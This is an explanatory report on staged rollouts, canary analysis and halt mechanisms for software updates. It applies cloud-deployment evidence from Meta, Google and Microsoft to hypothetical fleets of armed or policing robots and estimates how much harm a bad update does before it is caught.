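# Staged rollouts and halt mechanisms for fleets of armed and policing machines

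## What are staged rollouts and halts, and what problem do they address?

In a staged rollout, the operator of a large number of machines installs a new version of their software on a few first, watches how they behave, and extends it to more only if nothing has gone wrong. A halt is any means of stopping the new version's spread or the machines themselves. Companies that run large internet services use both every day, mostly to keep websites working. Armed forces are now acquiring machines that can injure, detain, threaten or penalise people on behalf of an authority (coercive machines, for short), and some police departments are trying out robots that might one day do the same. If many of these machines come to share software, a bad update could hurt many people before anyone understood what was happening.

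### Errors that strike together

In a hypothetical police force of a thousand human officers, each officer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly using force on somebody on any given day, independently of the others. Together they make one such error a day on average. Many days have none, some have two or three, and the worst day in ten years will most likely have six.

If a thousand machines running the same software replaced the officers, there would be no errors on most days. But on one day in a thousand, on average, a fault in the shared software would make every machine wrongly use force once. Each force would still average one error a day, or about 3,650 over ten years, but the machines' errors would happen a thousand at a time, on three or four days.

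The difference is in the variance, which measures how widely the daily total of errors swings around its average. If each of N machines errs with probability p, and the errors of any two machines have correlation ρ, the average is Np whatever the value of ρ, but the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With a thousand machines and p at one in a thousand, the variance is about 1 when ρ is zero, as with the officers, and about 999 when ρ is one. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 11.

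Both forces are simplified. Real officers share training, orders and prejudices, so their errors do cluster, and real machines with the same fault work in different streets and seldom all meet the condition that triggers it on the same day. Still, the machines' errors clearly tend to cluster more. *Correlated harm* is harm that many machines do at about the same time because they share a cause, and it is hidden in an average. A complaints office or a hospital that copes with one case a day cannot cope with a thousand at once, and the first victim's complaint arrives too late to help the others. But a shared cause also makes the fault easier to correct, because an operator can fix a thousand machines in an afternoon, something no one has done with a thousand officers.

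Common faults come largely from change. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, attributes most incidents at the company to new program versions and new settings. Testing misses some defects because test environments differ from the real one, and a release sent to every machine at once spreads those defects to all of them. Operators can't simply stop making changes, because security patches and fixes for old faults are changes too. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports up to 70 launches in some weeks, counting only new code that visibly changes an application. A staged rollout limits how many machines have a faulty update when somebody notices the fault, though it does not fix the update itself.

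### A patrol robot with a new threat detector

Imagine a city that runs a thousand patrol robots. Each has a threat detector, a program that uses camera images to estimate how likely it is that a person nearby is holding a weapon. When the estimate passes a threshold, the robot blocks the person's way, orders them to stand still and grips their arm if they walk on. The supplier has trained a new version that recognises more real guns than the old one. In poor light, the new version also mistakes folded umbrellas for rifles, but nobody knows this yet.

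The thousand robots are a *fleet*, meaning many machines that run the same software under one operator. The new detector is a *change*, meaning any new code, model, setting or data that the operator sends to the fleet. Lowering the threshold by a few points would also be a change, and might do as much damage as replacing the detector. A *bad change* is one that makes the machines do more harm than before.

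Suppose the operator installs the new detector on fifty robots. Those fifty are the *canary*, and the 950 that still run the old detector are the *control group*. The canary is 5 per cent of the fleet, which is at the upper end of ordinary practice. arc42's *Canary deployment*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, says that an online service usually starts with 1 to 5 per cent of requests. After a while, the operator compares the two groups. Google has a system that makes this comparison automatically, and Davidovič and Beyer (2018), who describe it in *Canary Analysis Service*, phrase the question as "Is the canary meaningfully worse?"

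The control group is needed because conditions can change during a rollout. In a wet week people carry umbrellas, hurry, and wear hoods, and any detector may raise more alarms. An operator who compared this week's alarms with last week's could not tell whether the new detector or the weather caused the increase. The 950 robots in the control group are out in the same rain, so comparing against them accounts for the weather. Google warns against before-and-after comparisons for this reason, giving the example of comparing a weekday with a weekend.

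The operator also has to keep the figures for the updated machines separate from those for the rest. In Google's worked example, a new version that fails 20 per cent of requests, running on 5 per cent of the traffic, produces an overall error rate of only 1 per cent, which can disappear among errors from other sources. A small canary limits the harm a bad update can do, but it also makes the fault harder to see in the overall figures. If fifty updated robots misbehave, the city's total for wrongful stops will barely change, and an operator who watches only that total may miss the problem.

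The word *canary* comes from mining. In the 1890s the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking small animals underground to warn of carbon monoxide, which overcomes them sooner than it does people. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review of the period, describes how explorers of the Snaefell mine used mice this way after a disaster there, and the US Bureau of Mines' *Gases Found in Coal Mines* (1916) recommended canaries as more sensitive than mice. Software engineers borrowed the name for the part of a service that receives a change first, although that part is no more sensitive than the rest and gives warning only because it receives the change earlier.

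If the fifty robots do no worse than the others, the operator might extend the new detector to two hundred, then to five hundred, then to the whole fleet. Each step is a *stage*, and the *bake time* is the minimum time a change must run at one stage before moving to the next. Google's chapter calls this the duration, and says it should be long enough for the canary to meet a representative sample of the conditions the whole fleet will meet. To expose the umbrella fault, the canary would have to run at dusk and in rain. If it had run for three dry days in June, every check would have missed the fault because it was a *latent fault*, a defect that does nothing until some later condition triggers it.

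If the canary does worse, the usual remedy is a *rollback*, which returns the machines to the previous version.

### Four things that people call stopping

On the third day of the rollout, it rains, and the operator learns that several canary robots have seized people carrying umbrellas. The operator orders a stop. That order could mean any of four actions, which have very different effects on the people in the street.

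| Act | The 50 robots with the new detector | The 950 robots with the old detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout halt | Keep the new detector and go on seizing people | Carry on, and do not receive the new detector |
| Rollback | Return to the old detector and carry on | Carry on |
| Switching off one function | Patrol and film, but can no longer grip anyone | The same, if the operator applies it to the whole fleet |
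| Operational halt | Stop moving, or at least stop using force | The same, if the operator applies it to the whole fleet |

A *rollout halt* is the easiest of the four to order, since the operator only has to hold off on the next stage. It protects people who would have met the robots in that stage, but not those who meet the fifty robots that already have the update. An official who hears that the city has "stopped the update" may well conclude, wrongly, that the danger is over.

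A rollback ends the bad change itself, provided the old version still works, but it doesn't necessarily undo the effects. Even in online services, as arc42 notes, requests can go back to the old version immediately, but full recovery also depends on whether the data the canary wrote in the meantime are compatible with that version. Suppose the robots' new detector had been adding the umbrella carriers to a list of armed people that the whole fleet consults. After the rollback, all thousand robots would still treat those people as armed, even with the old detector working perfectly. A rollback also doesn't free an arm that a robot is holding or heal one it has injured.

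A narrower option is to switch off one function. Engineers do this with a setting, often called a feature flag, that turns a single capability on or off without new code. It suits machines that can still do useful work without the dangerous function, but engineers must have planned for it and separated that function cleanly from the rest of the software.

An *operational halt* stops the machines, or their use of force, whatever the cause of the trouble. It is the only one of the four that helps when the operator does not know which change caused the trouble, or when no change did. It is also the hardest to carry out, because every machine has to receive the order and obey it. A halt is delayed by the *detection lag*, the time from the first harm until someone able to act knows of it, and by the *halt latency*, the time from the decision to stop until the last machine has stopped. If a robot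 loses its radio link, the halt latency has no upper limit unless the robot works under a *lease*, a permission to act that expires, stopping the robot, if the operator does not renew it.

### Which coercive machines exist in late 2026

Machines that choose and kill human targets have existed for about two years, in very small numbers. In 2024 a Ukrainian company sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut to attack whatever they found in a given area, and they killed at least two soldiers. This was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The evidence is weaker than that article suggests, because it comes from the drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds "if true". The claim is based on drones with human pilots that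 flew over afterwards and found the bodies, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). In the same article, a Ukrainian commander says that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. The company had no video feed from the drones or any other link to them once they were in the air, so the operators gave up any operational halt at launch.

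A later case had the same feature. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI flew at the propane tanks of a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who was arguing for a treaty on autonomous weapons days before a United Nations meeting on the subject, cites forensic analysis that found no link between the drone and a human operator. The drone's programmers had chosen a kind of target that did not include the people it killed.

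On a much larger scale, the United States plans to bring its military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a commander is to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and that the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would also set up its own component command. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, although the officials leading the project write that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. They describe the command's mission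 in terms of speed, scale and cost. For now it is a plan with a small staff, but putting large numbers of cheap machines under one headquarters is what it would take for a single change to reach a very large armed fleet.

Police forces are a long way behind. Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and about 2,000 of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots were in operation worldwide by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). That figure includes all customers, not only police. Har and Lauer's *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (2022) describes the first police killing by robot, in 2016, when officers in Dallas decided to kill a sniper and ended a standoff by detonating explosives that a robot had carried to him.

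*Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the New York police department's official policy of 4 February, covers three models from three manufacturers, including Spot, which it calls Digidog. A trained officer at the scene steers each robot by hand throughout. None of the robots carries a weapon, and the department forbids their use for routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control or immobilising a suspect. The imaginary patrol robot with its threat detector would break most of these rules.

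Robots that patrol by themselves mostly watch, and most deployments have not lasted. *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published by 404 Media with Proof News in August 2026, counts at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. Dublin, Ohio, dropped its park robot in May 2026 after less than ten months in which it led to no tickets or arrests. Salem, Oregon, came a little closer to enforcement in a trial that ended in April 2026. Its three robots photographed cars breaking the rules of a parking garage and shared data with the police.

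New schemes still keep appearing. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are exploring driverless patrol cars that would follow preset routes downtown and stream video to the department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026). *A Humanoid Robot, Complete With Uniform, Cap And High-Tech Sunglasses* (Charles, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot has joined the traffic police in China, but this is a single machine, and a short item in an entertainment outlet is weak evidence of what it can do.

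A homogeneous automated police force would need many machines that run the same software, make decisions without an operator, and have the power to use force. No police department has publicly fielded that combination or anything near it. The nearest military case involved ten quadcopters on one day in 2024. Evidence about how such a fleet would fail, and whether an operator could stop it, has to come from systems that already have some of these properties, such as cloud services, driverless taxis, automated stock trading, computerised welfare enforcement and air defence.

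## How does a staged rollout work, and how well does it catch bad changes?

Cloud services are the best documented of these systems, because several large companies have described how they release software and how often their releases fail. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published the most. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of data from the company's deployment tool, which ran more than 30,000 pipelines. A pipeline is the fixed series of steps that each change to a service goes through. In 97 per cent of the pipelines for services that run in Meta's standard way, no person had to approve a change before it reached every machine. Software made the decision, so stopping a bad change depended largely on how well the software could detect it.

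### One change, from the test environment to the whole fleet

Suppose an engineer at a photo-sharing service rewrites the program that shrinks uploaded pictures. The new version is faster, but it fails on a file format that some old phones produce. The service runs on ten thousand machines.

The change goes first to a test environment. At Meta, the last test stage before production (the machines that serve real users) receives copies of real traffic, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026). Teams at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, run artificial traffic and stress tests in shared environments, according to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*. Artificial requests can exercise most of a program's code, but Google warns that they poorly reproduce the stored data and open sessions that build up in a live system. On a billing system, they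 might charge real customers. Even so, automated builds and tests (Grubic and colleagues include small canary trials among these) stopped most of the releases that failed at Meta, except those of machine-learning models. The photo program passes its tests because none of the test pictures come from old phones.

Next, the pipeline installs the change on a canary. A common plan at Meta is to update 1 per cent of a service, then 10 per cent, then all of it, so the photo service would start with a hundred machines. The choice of machines also matters. Meta's largest service, which produces its web pages, runs on more than half a million machines. Each new version goes first to machines that serve only Meta's employees, then to those that serve 2 per cent of public traffic, and then to the rest. Microsoft sets aside two complete regions, or groups of data centres, as canaries. They host some of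 its own services and a few outside customers, invited to make usage there resemble usage elsewhere. Employees and volunteers tolerate faults more readily, but they may own few old phones, so testing on them alone could miss faults that affect those phones.

While the change runs on the canary, the pipeline runs health checks. In Meta's system, the Service Health Checker, every check has three parts:

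- A query fetches a measurement, such as the share of uploads that fail. Its author leaves the list of machines blank, and the deployment software fills in the updated machines and a matched group of unchanged ones.
- A threshold turns the measurements into a pass or a fail.
- A phase rule, which Meta's engineers call a workflow predicate, fixes the stages at which the check runs. It can keep a measurement that needs heavy traffic from producing random failures on a tiny canary.

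The threshold can be a fixed limit or a comparison with the control group. Suppose 0.4 per cent of uploads fail on the old version at night, and 1.1 per cent fail in the evening, when the network is busy. On a faulty new version, 0.8 per cent fail at night. A fixed limit of 1 per cent would pass the faulty version at night and reject a sound one in the evening. A comparison gets both right. At night the faulty canary fails twice as often as the control group, and in the evening a sound canary would do no worse than the control group. KL and colleagues found comparisons more useful than fixed limits for this reason, especially for catching faults that build up slowly or depend on traffic.

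Comparing the canary with a control group can miss problems that affect both. If the two groups share a database and the new version overloads it, both slow down and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore advises operators to check absolute measures as well.

A machine that has just restarted behaves differently from one that has been running for weeks, whatever version it has, partly because it has not yet refilled its memory with frequently used data. Davidovich and Chamley, engineers at the navigation app Waze and at Google, therefore recommend in their guide *Canary analysis* using freshly started machines on the old version as the control group.

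Every Meta service starts with default checks on processor and memory use, crashes and errors. Its owners can add others, but most never change the defaults. Google suggests using at most about a dozen measurements, ranked by how closely they track problems that users would notice. For the photo service, failed and slow uploads would rank near the top. Processor use would rank lower, since a busier machine may serve people just as well. A change can also damage other services that its owner never thought about, so Meta's system identifies closely connected services and runs their checks too.

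If a check fails, most Meta pipelines automatically restore the previous version, while others pause and call the engineer on duty. The system tracks which machines have the change, so it rolls back only those. Some companies keep the old version running on a second set of machines and can send users back to it at once. Meta updates machines in place, because a second set for its largest service would need another 500,000 machines. Rolling back therefore requires another round of updates.

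Bake times, the waits after each stage of a rollout, vary widely. Amazon's cloud division, as quoted by the software vendor Graphite, typically waits at least an hour after updating a single machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. It also waits for a minimum number of requests, since an hour without photo uploads doesn't test whether uploading works. Microsoft sets its bake times centrally so that developers cannot shorten them, and wants them to cover different kinds of use, such as office workers who may come online in the morning and gamers in the evening.

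Meta's largest service releases a new version every three hours, which leaves far less time for checks. The checks run every minute while the update is still spreading, and compare the last three minutes with a three-minute period before the rollout began. Google warns against this kind of before-and-after comparison. If errors rise too far in one region, the pipeline pauses updates there. If too much of the service is paused, the pipeline starts a rollback.

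A change that passes the canary stage moves on to whole regions. Microsoft first runs a pilot phase on more varied hardware, then proceeds region by region. Its regions are paired, each holding a copy of the other's data, and a change reaches one region in a pair before the other. The rollout of a storage service at Meta goes through more than 20 stages, with a bake time of an hour for the early ones and ten minutes for the rest. The pipeline runs only from nine to six on working days and usually finishes on the second day.

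Failed rollouts at Meta usually failed either very early or very late. The late failures occurred because some faults, such as a slight loss of speed, show only at scale. Grubic and colleagues therefore recommend fully updating one region partway through, instead of waiting until the last step to finish any region.

### False alarms

Checks can pass a bad change or fail a good one. *Recall* is the share of bad changes that they catch, and *precision* is the share of their alarms that are correct. KL and colleagues consider a check that often raises false alarms worse than no check at all, because its owners learn to ignore it. Engineers at Meta stopped investigating such alarms and asked to delete the checks. Each false alarm also delayed a good change and the changes waiting behind it, and left more of the fleet partly updated.

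Google had the same problem earlier. Davidovič and Beyer report that some users of its Canary Analysis Service mistrusted the results, ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. By 2018 the service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It does not alter the machines itself; a separate tool installs the canary and requests an evaluation. The service then compares at least five minutes of data from machines with and without the change, and returns a pass or a fail. It gives no confidence score because its designers did not want each rollout tool to interpret a score of, say, 80 per cent differently.

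Google's service reduces false alarms by learning which differences are normal for a given program and no longer counting them as failures. But if engineers keep retrying a harmful change, the service eventually treats the harm as normal and lets the change through.

CloudKitchens, a company that handles food orders, tried another remedy. Its first system rolled back a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable measurements caused many needless rollbacks, according to Dauginis and Chen in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. The company then sorted its checks into three classes, so that a failed check triggers an immediate rollback if it is proven, calls an engineer if it is less mature, and is only recorded if it is experimental. A check moves up a class once it has performed well.

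Meta reduced its false-alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent in one year. Its engineers labelled each verdict as right or wrong, using evidence such as whether someone tried the same change again after a rollback. They showed owners which of their checks performed badly and let them test revisions against 30 days of past data before using them. They also improved the defaults. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards had.

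KL and colleagues do not say whether their false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent is a share of good changes or a share of alarms. Suppose a thousand changes go through in a week, ten of them are bad, and the checks catch nine. If 2.7 per cent of the good changes set off an alarm, there are about 27 false alarms and nine true ones, so an engineer who assumes that every alarm is false will usually be right. If instead 2.7 per cent of the alarms are false, nearly every alarm deserves attention. The second reading fits better with Meta's audit, in which two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found a rate close to the reported one. The paper doesn't give recall, the share of bad changes caught, for the same year, so the published numbers can't rule out that looser thresholds reduced false alarms by letting more bad changes through.

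In their 2023 paper on Meta's deployment tool, Grubic and colleagues reported false-alarm rates of 11.5 per cent for regular services and 41.3 per cent for the largest, whose owners set strict thresholds. These rates are not comparable with the later figures, because they counted an alarm as false when a person looked at it and let the change proceed, and people sometimes do that when the alarm is right.

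### Finding the guilty change among hundreds

More than 300 rollouts may take place in Microsoft's cloud in a day, and about 45 per cent of its clusters (groups of machines) receive several in the same day. So when machines start to crash, an operator first has to find out which change, if any, is responsible. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors all the rollouts together.

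Gandalf first sorts error messages into types and forecasts from the previous 30 days how often each should occur. It flags an anomaly when the actual count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast. For each change that might be responsible, it then calculates a score:

S = Σ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

Here Pᵢ is the number of faults on machines within a given period after they received the change, and B is the number in the 72 hours before they received it. A fault that was already common therefore counts for little. The periods are one hour, one day, three days and the whole time since the change, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Shorter periods get more weight because a fault that soon follows an update is more likely to come from it.

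The system also checks where the faults occur, and drops a suspected change unless it accounts for at least 80 per cent of the machines that show the fault. It gradually gives older changes less weight, so that a new fault doesn't count against last month's update. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determines whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault has affected.

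Gandalf runs this analysis at two speeds. The fast version looks at the hour before and after each update and gives an answer in about five minutes. The slow version covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Microsoft explains in a later article that some faults take several days to appear. In one case, an update to networking software made machines crash one to three days after they received it. Gandalf traced the crashes to that update while it was still in the canary stage, although many other updates were under way in the same clusters.

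For updates to the machines that host customers' programs, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had a precision of 92.4 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. The recall figure means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage during the period, not that Gandalf caught every bad change, which is what 100 per cent recall would usually mean.

The Gandalf paper reports 94.9 per cent precision and 99.8 per cent recall for the software that manages the cloud, over more than 1,200 regional deployments. But Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which two were false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of the 39 known problems, a recall of about 95 per cent, which is still good. The published 99.8 per cent is roughly the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing, and that share would be high even for a poor detector, because most deployments have nothing wrong with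 them.

Li and colleagues also report that Gandalf blocked 99.2 per cent of suspicious rollouts before they reached production. That figure covers only rollouts Gandalf stopped at some point, so it is evidence of early detection but excludes any it missed.

People can override a correct alarm. During one update to the software that allocates computing power, Gandalf issued a stop in the canary regions. The team responsible said, based on past experience, that its update had not caused the failures, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf issued another stop in the pilot regions, and this time the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. Under Meta's 2023 definition, the first stop would have counted as a false alarm.

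### Size, duration and measurements

An operator has to choose the canary's size, duration and measurements together, because each restricts the others. A small canary exposes few people to a fault but produces evidence slowly, so detecting rare faults requires a larger canary or a longer wait. Davidovich and Chamley ask for at least 50 readings of each measurement, which takes 50 minutes at one reading a minute, and an analysis with several such runs can last hours.

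A long canary delays the next change. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries confuse the comparison, so a team that releases 20 times a day can't give each change a week. The time of day also matters, because faults that slow a service down often appear only under heavy load. A short canary at three in the morning would probably miss them.

A larger canary gives evidence faster but exposes more people, and some services are hard to divide finely. At CloudKitchens, a service that ran as only two copies needed a third to run the new version and a fourth to run the old one for comparison, so the smallest possible canary received a quarter of the traffic. The engineers changed how the company routes requests so that a new copy could receive a much smaller share. They also added Fisher's exact test, a statistical method for comparing proportions that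 works well with small numbers, and found that it gave useful answers sooner.

The choice of measurements affects how large the canary must be and how long it must run. Crashes and failed requests show up almost at once, even on a few machines, but a change in queue length may take a larger canary or more time to detect. Adding measurements increases both the chance of noticing a fault and the number of false alarms. As a compromise, Google starts with a very small canary and checks only for the clearest signs of trouble, then adds subtler measurements as the canary grows.

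A slow rollout can be dangerous. In early 2018 Microsoft had to protect millions of machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in processors. It set Gandalf to catch as many problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them all. In rare emergencies, Microsoft can also send a change to all of Azure at once.

### What the published figures leave out

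The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Waze. Davidovich and Chamley write that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate is plausible, but it is the company's own and appears in an article that recommends a tool Google helped to build. The article gives no data or method, so nobody outside Waze can check the figure.

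At CloudKitchens, canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, and Dauginis and Chen say that many of these could have affected users. The canaries caught 82 per cent more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28 per cent. Improved checks probably explain the difference, though worse code would produce the same pattern. The company assesses most of its rollback decisions with a language model and only a sample by hand. Some of the blocked faults would have done little damage, so the number of outages prevented is lower than the number of releases blocked.

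Meta's deployment data come closest to showing how many bad changes get through a staged rollout. Engineers later reverted or patched 0.92 per cent of completed deployments of regular services and 3.14 per cent of those of the largest services. Grubic and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on missed bugs, because engineers sometimes revert a change for other reasons. But the true rates could be higher, because the figures leave out faults that nobody noticed and faults that the next routine release happened to fix.

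The percentages look small partly because most changes are good. Meta's pipelines stopped 5.4 per cent of deployments to regular services and 6.2 per cent to the largest. If every deployment that was stopped or later reverted had been bad, the pipelines would have missed about one bad change in seven at the regular services and one in three at the largest. This calculation is crude because some deployments stopped due to timeouts or false alarms, but the result is less reassuring than the 0.92 per cent figure.

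No published study compares the harm in a fleet that stages its changes with the harm in a similar fleet that receives each change all at once. KL and colleagues say Meta's checks prevent a "significant number" of serious incidents each year, but give no count. Davidovič and Beyer think Google's service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They add that teams without the service have noticeably more such outages, but careful teams may be more likely to adopt it.

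Google's engineers considered ignoring some of the service's "fail" verdicts and letting those changes proceed to see what happened. They decided against this experiment because too many other things determine how bad an outage becomes. Instead, they studied large outages that the service could have prevented with a feature it lacked, and counted the cost of each outage as the value of adding that feature. This method helps to improve the service, but it can't show how much harm the existing service prevents.

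There is even less evidence about changes to machine-learning models, although 44 per cent of Meta's pipelines deploy them. Engineers later reverted or patched only 0.012 per cent of those deployments, but that figure may miss some bad models, because new models arrive continuously and can replace a bad one before anybody needs to revert it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied canaries for models retrained because the world has changed. In those cases, conditions are still shifting while the operator compares the old and new models, and faulty data may have corrupted the new one.

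## How much harm is done before a bad change is caught?

The harm from a bad change depends on how often each machine does damage, how many machines have the change, and how long they keep it. Exposure, measured in machine-days, is the number of machines with the change multiplied by the number of days they have it.

### Harm rate times exposure

Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this sum for online services. In their model, a failure causes downtime equal to the share of users who have the new version, multiplied by the average time engineers take to fix it. For machines that hurt people it is more useful to count cases:

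H = h × n × T

Here H is the expected number of cases, h is the number of cases that one machine with the change causes per day, n is the number of machines with the change, and T is the number of days until the last of them has stopped or returned to the old version.

In an example with invented numbers, a police force has 10,000 robots, each of which has 20 encounters with people a day. With the current software, the robots use force wrongly once in a million encounters, or about once every five days across the fleet. An update raises the rate to one in 10,000. One robot with the update then causes an average of 0.002 wrongful uses of force a day, and all 10,000 together cause 20.

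If the force installs the update on every robot at once, the first wrongful use of force happens after 72 minutes on average. If investigators then take three days to confirm it, the robots wrongly use force on another 60 people in that time, for a total of 61. If the force instead installs the update on a canary group of 100 robots, or 1 per cent of the fleet, the first case happens after five days on average. The expected number of further cases during the investigation is 0.6, for a total of 1.6.

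The same calculation works for any canary. T consists of the wait for the first case, the detection lag D and the halt latency L. The wait lasts 1/(hn) days on average, so it always costs exactly one case, and the total is

H = 1 + hn(D + L)

A smaller canary reduces only the second term, so a canary with a hundredth of the robots reduces the harm by a factor of 38, not 100. The halt latency hardly matters in this example, because a few seconds or minutes add almost nothing to three days. But halting only the rollout leaves the canary running, and it goes on causing a case every five days.

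If an operator waits for somebody to get hurt before halting a change, the expected number of people hurt can't be less than one. To lower it, the operator has to watch for milder events that come earlier, such as robots reaching for someone carrying an umbrella and then pulling back. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, discuss such "leading indicators" for driverless cars, including near misses and times when a human driver has to take over. It is hard to know how closely these events track real accidents.

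If the investigators know which version each robot was running, a single case in the canary is strong evidence that the new version is at fault, because a hundred robots with the old software would produce one only every 500 days. After a release to the whole force, there is no control group, and the first confirmed case looks like the ones the old software produced every five days. The figure of 61 optimistically assumes that the force stops at that first case.

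### What a quiet canary proves

Suppose the canary runs for two days, which is a long bake time by the standards of Amazon or Meta. An update a hundred times worse than the old software would cause an average of only 0.4 cases in the canary over those two days. If cases occur independently, there is a chance of e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, that the canary would show no cases and the update would move to the next stage.

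Under the *rule of three*, if n encounters pass without a case, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, because when the expected number of cases is three, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the canary must complete 30,000 encounters without a case, which takes 15 days. The operator must then wait three more days, because investigators may still be working on an incident from the last day.

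Smaller deteriorations take much longer to rule out. If the update made the robots ten times worse rather than a hundred times worse, the canary would need 150 days to detect it. To show that the new software matches the old software's rate of one case in a million encounters, the canary would need three million clean encounters, which would take more than four years. The whole force would collect that many in 15 days.

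A robot may perform only a handful of actions in the time a web server handles thousands of requests, so a short canary trial can miss a high failure rate. In *ICAN-Deploy*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) ran canaries on a simulated robot arm, each lasting 30 seconds and including five attempts to grasp an object. Even if all five grasps succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three is too rough for so few trials). This did not affect their result, because the experiment tested whether a robot can keep its certified identity through an update.

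Makers of driverless cars face the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. According to an analysis that Bishop and colleagues cite, a new type of car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse than those drivers.

Other evidence about the machine can reduce this burden, though not by enough. Bishop and colleagues report that an assessor already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than required would still need 69 million miles. Such prior confidence may also be misplaced. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose makers have "proved" that the chance of an accident is one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the proof is wrong and the real figure is one in a hundred, the overall chance is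 about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the doubt about the proof, so careful monitoring remains worthwhile however good the proof looks.

The old version's clean record is only limited evidence that the new version is safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a driverless car's safe driving in winter counts as evidence that it is safe in summer. Even for an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving soon adds almost nothing. The software stays the same in this example. The method doesn't yet cover software updates, where the case for reusing old evidence is probably weaker because the system being tested has itself changed.

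These calculations also assume that someone can recognise a case. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A police robot's log would have to distinguish people the robot wrongly seized from armed people it failed to stop.

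Some cases are hard to classify. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car brakes and there is no crash, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, and an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if a robot grips a man's arm and he hurts nobody, the force may have prevented harm or may have been unnecessary.

### Stages that move faster than the evidence

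Most published schedules rely on faults showing up quickly. LinkedIn releases go through standard steps of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of users, and most of these experiments finish within a week, according to *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021). Zhao, Liu and Deb of Uber give an example in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) with steps of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 per cent, each lasting one day.

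If the imaginary police force copied Uber's example, its rollout would reach more robots while investigators were still working on the first case. In about four rollouts out of five, every robot would have the update before the investigators finished. The table gives the expected number of cases for three ways of releasing the update, with detection lags of three and 60 days. A 60-day lag is plausible for wrongful force, since people who are injured or detained may complain late or not at all.

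| Release of the bad update | Cases with a 3-day lag | Cases with a 60-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 robots at once | 61 | about 1,200 |
| 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 per cent, one day each | 26 | about 1,165 |
| 1 per cent, held until investigators confirm a case | 1.6 | 13 |

The five-day rollout prevents more than half the harm when the lag is short and about 3 per cent when it is long. With the long lag, the rollout would still look properly staged to an outside observer, but the check before each step compares numbers that do not yet include the harm. The canary that waits does far better, because its hundred robots cause only 12 more cases in 60 days.

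Each stage therefore has to run long enough for a case to happen and then be detected. With the long lag, the first stage would take 15 days plus 60. A second stage with 1,000 robots would collect its 30,000 encounters in a day and a half, but would still have to wait 60 days for the results. Five such stages would take most of a year.

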